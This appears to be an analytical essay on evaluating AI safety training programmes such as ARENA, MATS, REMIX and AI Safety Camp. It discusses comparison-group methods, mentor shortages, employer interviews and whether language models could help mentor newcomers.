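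Suppose a bootcamp scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Twenty people score between 80 and 84, and twenty between 75 and 79. Eighteen months later, ten of the admitted twenty work on AI safety full time, and so do seven of the rejected twenty. The placement rate for the first group is 50%, but 35% of very similar people got there without the bootcamp, so its effect is closer to 15 percentage points.

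Even that 15-point difference probably overstates the bootcamp's effect a little, because the admitted group scored about five points higher on the application on average. If each extra application point normally goes with a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of entering the field, then admitting stronger people accounts for five of the 15 percentage points, and the bootcamp accounts for the other ten. A regression discontinuity design makes this correction systematically by estimating how outcomes rise with scores on each side of the cutoff, then measuring the jump at the cutoff.

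Programmes already have the scores, and career histories are often public, so much of the work could be done without another survey. Programmes would need a legal basis, such as the applicants' consent, to use application data this way. They should also publish their definition of success before looking at the results, and ideally have someone judge each career without knowing whether the applicant was admitted.

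Someone who narrowly misses ARENA can work through its free materials or join TARA, so a comparison with rejected applicants would measure ARENA against the next best option. That is probably the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, but it would understate how much the exercises teach.

### The case against relying on it

The small size of most programmes makes their effects hard to measure. In the invented example, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 30 points either way, so the data would be consistent with a bootcamp that had no effect or one that had a large effect. With 200 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points. ARENA takes fewer than 30 people at a time, so it would need many runs to reach that size or would have to pool its results with other programmes. BlueDot may be large enough to reach it alone.

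Kidd mainly objected that MATS exists to get talented people into the field quickly, not only to find people who would never have entered it. That is a reasonable aim, especially for people who think dangerous AI may be only a few years away, and BlueDot could make the same argument about its 85. But showing that a programme speeds people up still requires a comparison. The date of someone's first AI safety job is easy to record, and if the programme works, the people it admits should start those jobs earlier than the people it narrowly rejects.

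Courses may also save employers work by screening applicants. For an organisation with hundreds of applicants, ARENA on a CV is useful evidence even if the course taught that person nothing, because more than 500 others applied for the same run and didn't get in. Thomas-Walters accepted this point. But it implies that funders are partly paying for selection, and a coding test and an interview could provide much of the same signal without five weeks of teaching.

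The objection I find hardest to answer is that a near-miss comparison leaves out exceptional people, because they are never near the cutoff. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good's bootcamps said that the three best people in a group of 15 often seem to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a bootcamp. Both could be right, but neither has data. A funder can use her method to decide whether to add ten places to a bootcamp, but not whether the bootcamp should exist.

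A lottery could show whether a programme changed what its participants did afterwards. The programme would shortlist twice as many strong applicants as it had places for, admit half of them at random, and follow both halves. Kidd resisted this for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and want the best ones. Courses don't have that problem, since no senior researcher has to take on anyone in particular. Many people would still feel it was unfair to turn away an outstanding applicant by chance, but BlueDot's courses are free, short and frequent, so it could offer those applicants a place some months later. The two groups could then be compared only until the second group started, but that would still show whether the course sped people up.

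In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a survey response rate, tries to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, and reports a full cost per outcome, with caveats. ML4Good chose its measures of success before surveying its alumni, though not before teaching them.

ML4Good has no comparison group yet, but says it will aim to include one for its next cohort. It could draw on the applicants it interviews but doesn't admit. It has run around twelve bootcamps a year, at a cost of about €30,000 each, or €1,500 per participant. For each one it interviews about 40 people and admits about 20, which leaves roughly 240 people a year who were interviewed but didn't get in, although only some of them will have been close to the cutoff.

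## What employers, mentors and observers say is missing

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders about what people entering AI safety lack. Employers valued the technical training that bootcamps provide, but found research taste the hardest skill to develop. When hiring, they relied most on references from people who had worked with the candidate.

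Both findings follow from the shortage of senior people. An organisation that can offer little supervision looks for people who can already decide what to do next, which is hard to judge from a CV or interview. A colleague who has watched the candidate work can judge it much better, but their reference is only useful if the employer trusts their standards. One complaint about ordinary academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

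MATS suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. A bootcamp TA could probably fill in about half of it. After several weeks, the TA knows how quickly participants write code and how well they explain themselves to a partner. But the questions in the exercises are chosen in advance, so the TA sees little of participants' research taste or independence. Even a fellowship may be too short to judge independence, since employers said that three-month projects often don't reveal whether a fellow can work alone or only does well under close supervision.

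Some employers wanted a shorter, four-week work trial that would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. ARENA is about that long, and Redwood's first bootcamp served partly as such a trial. But these employers want to see how someone works in their own organisation, so a general course could only replace the trial if employers helped run it.

Employers also wanted people who can navigate large codebases that many engineers share. ARENA's exercises are small by design and give little practice at this. This gap looks easier to close than the gap in taste, because a course could set tasks on a large open-source project. Someone would still have to review the changes.

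In governance, the main gap was knowledge of how government works. A reading list can cover which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. But the people MATS interviewed said that political timing, relationships across party lines and the habits of a bureaucracy require direct experience, through mentorships and internships in government. They rated a placement inside a real policy process far above a policy project done in isolation, and BlueDot's governance course is closer to the isolated project. MATS held fewer interviews about governance, so there is less evidence for these findings.

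MATS runs a mentorship programme, and its write-up includes a request for donations. Several of the write-up's recommendations, such as evaluations by mentors, are things a fellowship can supply and a course can't. Teichman describes the results as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. But the results also include a complaint that applies to MATS's own fellowship, that three-month projects are too short.

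### Recruiting more mentors

MATS recruits more mentors rather than trying to replace them, and it makes mentoring easier by providing money, housing, offices and staff. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the organisation picks its mentors first and then lets them choose their own fellows, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Fellows then spend about three months on research under their mentor, and some stay longer. The latest programme, MATS's *Autumn 2026* cohort, lasted ten weeks, and fellows could apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

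The programme has grown quickly:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | about 3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The number of MATS fellows roughly doubled while the number of mentors rose more than fourfold. MATS has found many more researchers willing to mentor, but there are now fewer fellows per mentor. Some of the newer mentors may share a fellow or take only one. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, so about one in 18 got in. It has moved to three cohorts a year. If all three were as large as the summer 2026 cohort, they would have room for 360 people, about a sixth of that summer's applicants.

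Mentoring also takes time from research. Rocket and colleagues surveyed mentors, and 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come from their own projects. MATS employs research managers to take over some of the support, but the median mentor thought this had freed only four productive hours over the programme.

MATS itself relies on courses to save its mentors' time. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, it told applicants that the ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS, put 30 people through a month-long remote curriculum that ended in a short research sprint. The curriculum taught them the basics and let Nanda see how they worked, and only the ten who then became fellows received months of close supervision.

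Judging by fellows' own ratings, research taste seems to improve slowly even with a mentor. On a ten-point scale, the fellows in that cohort thought their breadth of knowledge had risen by 1.93 points, their technical depth by 1.53 and their research taste by 1.35. These ratings have the same weaknesses as ARENA's. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference and that 16% could found a new research organisation. But the mentors had picked these fellows themselves and had not made the same assessment at the start.

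MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS's commentary emphasises connections and credentials over skill, although skill was the most common answer. A good course can also teach skills and introduce people to each other, but these references came from mentors. MATS warns that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni.

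*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey, which 72 alumni of the first four programmes answered (a 46% response rate). Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. This complicates the case for mentors, because courses can also provide peers, without using up anyone's research time. However, the comparison somewhat overstates what courses can offer, because MATS fellows have passed a much harsher selection and all of them are doing research.

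MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Without a comparison group, that figure can't show how much the mentors contributed.

### REMIX: many juniors and a shared method

Redwood Research tried to spread the time of a few experienced people across many participants. Its REMIX programme, planned for 30 to 50 people in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23, had participants work in parallel on mechanistic interpretability for about a month. The first week resembled MLAB. After that, participants investigated how small language models produce particular behaviours, and they read and criticised each other's findings. Redwood's staff directed the work by default, so participants didn't need to bring a research question.

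A group that size needs a common way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and Redwood's was a method called causal scrubbing. Suppose a team believes that one part of a model passes on only whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The team can run the model on a sentence with a plural subject, but replace that part's activity with its activity on a different sentence with a plural subject. If the team is right, the model's predictions should hardly change. If they change a lot, that part must be passing on something else as well.

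This method checks research results roughly as ARENA's automatic tests check exercises, and Redwood Research hoped it would make the results of so many people much quicker to review. Redwood acknowledged that the method can reject an explanation but can't confirm one. It also can't help anyone decide which behaviours are worth explaining, so the staff still made that judgment.

The sharpest criticism of REMIX came in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous series whose contributors included one senior and one junior safety researcher. They wrote that many REMIX projects had inadequate research mentorship and failed in ways that Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They based this on conversations but didn't name the projects or say how many people they had spoken to. Writing as Omega, they later estimated, as outsiders guessing, that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending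 had gone on scaling up projects such as REMIX before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. Omega also notes that Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, had come to see growing so fast as a mistake.

Participants have published little that would settle whether courses can replace mentorship. One former participant in Redwood's programmes told Omega about unused servers that had cost more than $10,000, a complaint about spending rather than supervision. Another wrote very warmly about REMIX, but mostly about how good life there had felt.

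The published research is better evidence that some projects worked. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how an early language model completes a phrase like "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. It credits REMIX with many of the ideas, techniques and collaborations behind the paper. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates part of the search for the model components that produce a behaviour, and says it "would not have been possible" without REMIX's support. Arthur Conmy, one of its authors, was supervising MATS fellows by the summer of 2025.

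But neither paper shows that juniors can manage without mentors. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* began with experiments by two co-authors, and a third supervised the empirical work and the writing. Redwood kept supporting the project after the month ended. The team also thanked Nanda for a research meeting, and Nanda held advising calls with several REMIX teams. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, Nanda calls detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher one of the best ways to improve. Nanda published a recording of one call as an experiment, unsure whether advice on someone else's project would help other people. If it does, recordings would be an easy way to put some of a mentor's judgment into a curriculum.

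Poor mentoring isn't the only explanation for the projects that failed. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood was already losing faith in mechanistic interpretability before REMIX began. Redwood had used causal scrubbing to score explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris remembers wondering during a week's break in the programme whether the field made sense at all, and he now thinks Redwood should not have worked on it. If he is right, closer supervision might have produced tidier papers on questions that mattered less than Redwood had hoped. Senior researchers can also have poor research taste, and when they direct everyone's work in a programme, they pass on their mistakes along with their skills.

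REMIX may have been more useful for finding people. By the spring of 2023, ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had three employees and two people on work trials who had come to it through Redwood. Some of them may have come to Redwood through MLAB or a job application rather than REMIX.

### Mentors in name only

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams to carry out a research project, usually online and part-time. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors, and was surprised to find that participants got little from the mentoring. Most mentors did not "really put in the hours". Their teams made every decision themselves, and the mentors mainly gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. Participants did value working in a group on something that excited them, with a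 little structure to keep them going.

The camp's coordinator replied that earlier camps had mostly given teams a list of willing mentors after the teams had settled on a topic, and had matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable one. These interviews are therefore weak evidence of how much a committed mentor helps. They do show that a programme can advertise mentors and provide hardly any mentoring, which is a reason to ask how many hours a mentor spends with each person before comparing any fellowship with a course.

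The camp has since reversed the order, so mentors propose projects and people apply to join them. The results were mixed at first. At least half the teams in one camp explored different angles from those their mentors had planned, and the coordinator heard from about three mentors who were somewhat negative about the experience and three who were positive.

Some people did well out of the older format. In Arb Research's assessment, Holton and Yagudin identified eight participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps whose careers had plausibly changed direction. They started with the 21 who had published research on AI or AI safety for the first time since attending, not counting their camp project, and excluded those with earlier research experience. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, was working at Redwood Research at the time of the assessment and later mentored fellows at MATS. At least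 the fourth and fifth camps had few well-matched mentors, so close mentoring can't have been necessary for everyone.

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp. The survey covered only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, and four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment work. Holton and Yagudin put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. They couldn't make the same estimate for MATS, which had published nothing comparable, so it's unclear whether MATS's heavier mentoring is worth the extra cost. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one person who had attended both wrote that the camp had influenced their decision to go deeper into AI safety but had mattered less to them than MATS, which is full-time and in person.

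Apart Research's hackathons give newcomers even less time. Teams work on a small project over a weekend or so and get some feedback on what they produce. Participants can quickly find out whether they enjoy research, and a finished project gives them something to show. But *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* points out that shorter programmes push people towards easier projects, and that most teams couldn't be very ambitious even with the camp's roughly hundred hours of work. A weekend allows about a fifth of that. A team can learn from the feedback at the end that it chose a poor question, but by then it has no time to choose another. Hackathons teach taste only if people come back and try again, or go on to a longer project with someone who can advise them along the way.

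### Could an AI model do the mentoring?

Newcomers can already ask a language model most of the questions they would take to a TA, at any hour. But the employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the model how to fix it. Juniors often accepted whatever the model wrote, and someone later had to rewrite it. A newcomer using an AI assistant can therefore produce a lot of work without learning to judge its quality.

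The same employers expected demand for junior people who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years. Most technical organisations now want what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly test ideas within an existing research programme. Many expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable as AI takes over routine work. If these employers are right, taste, which bootcamps struggle to teach, will become more valuable, and the coding skills they teach best will be worth less by themselves.

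AI models may be able to supply some of that taste. Much of what mentors help with in a weekly meeting is deciding which experiment to run next. If a model does this well, a newcomer with a well-defined question could get that help at any time. Picking a question worth months of someone's time is a separate skill, which the model may lack. The newcomer may also learn little from a model that chooses good experiments, especially if they simply run whatever it suggests. Employers also want a reference from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, which a model can't easily provide.

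MATS's interviews can't show whether a model can mentor anyone, but a course could test this fairly easily. ARENA's participants already spend their last week on a project. Half of them, chosen at random, could discuss their plans each morning with a model told to question their reasoning but not make decisions for them, while the other half worked with the TAs as usual. Everyone would then plan a second project without help, and experienced researchers would grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. ARENA's groups are small, so it would have to repeat the experiment over several runs of the course.
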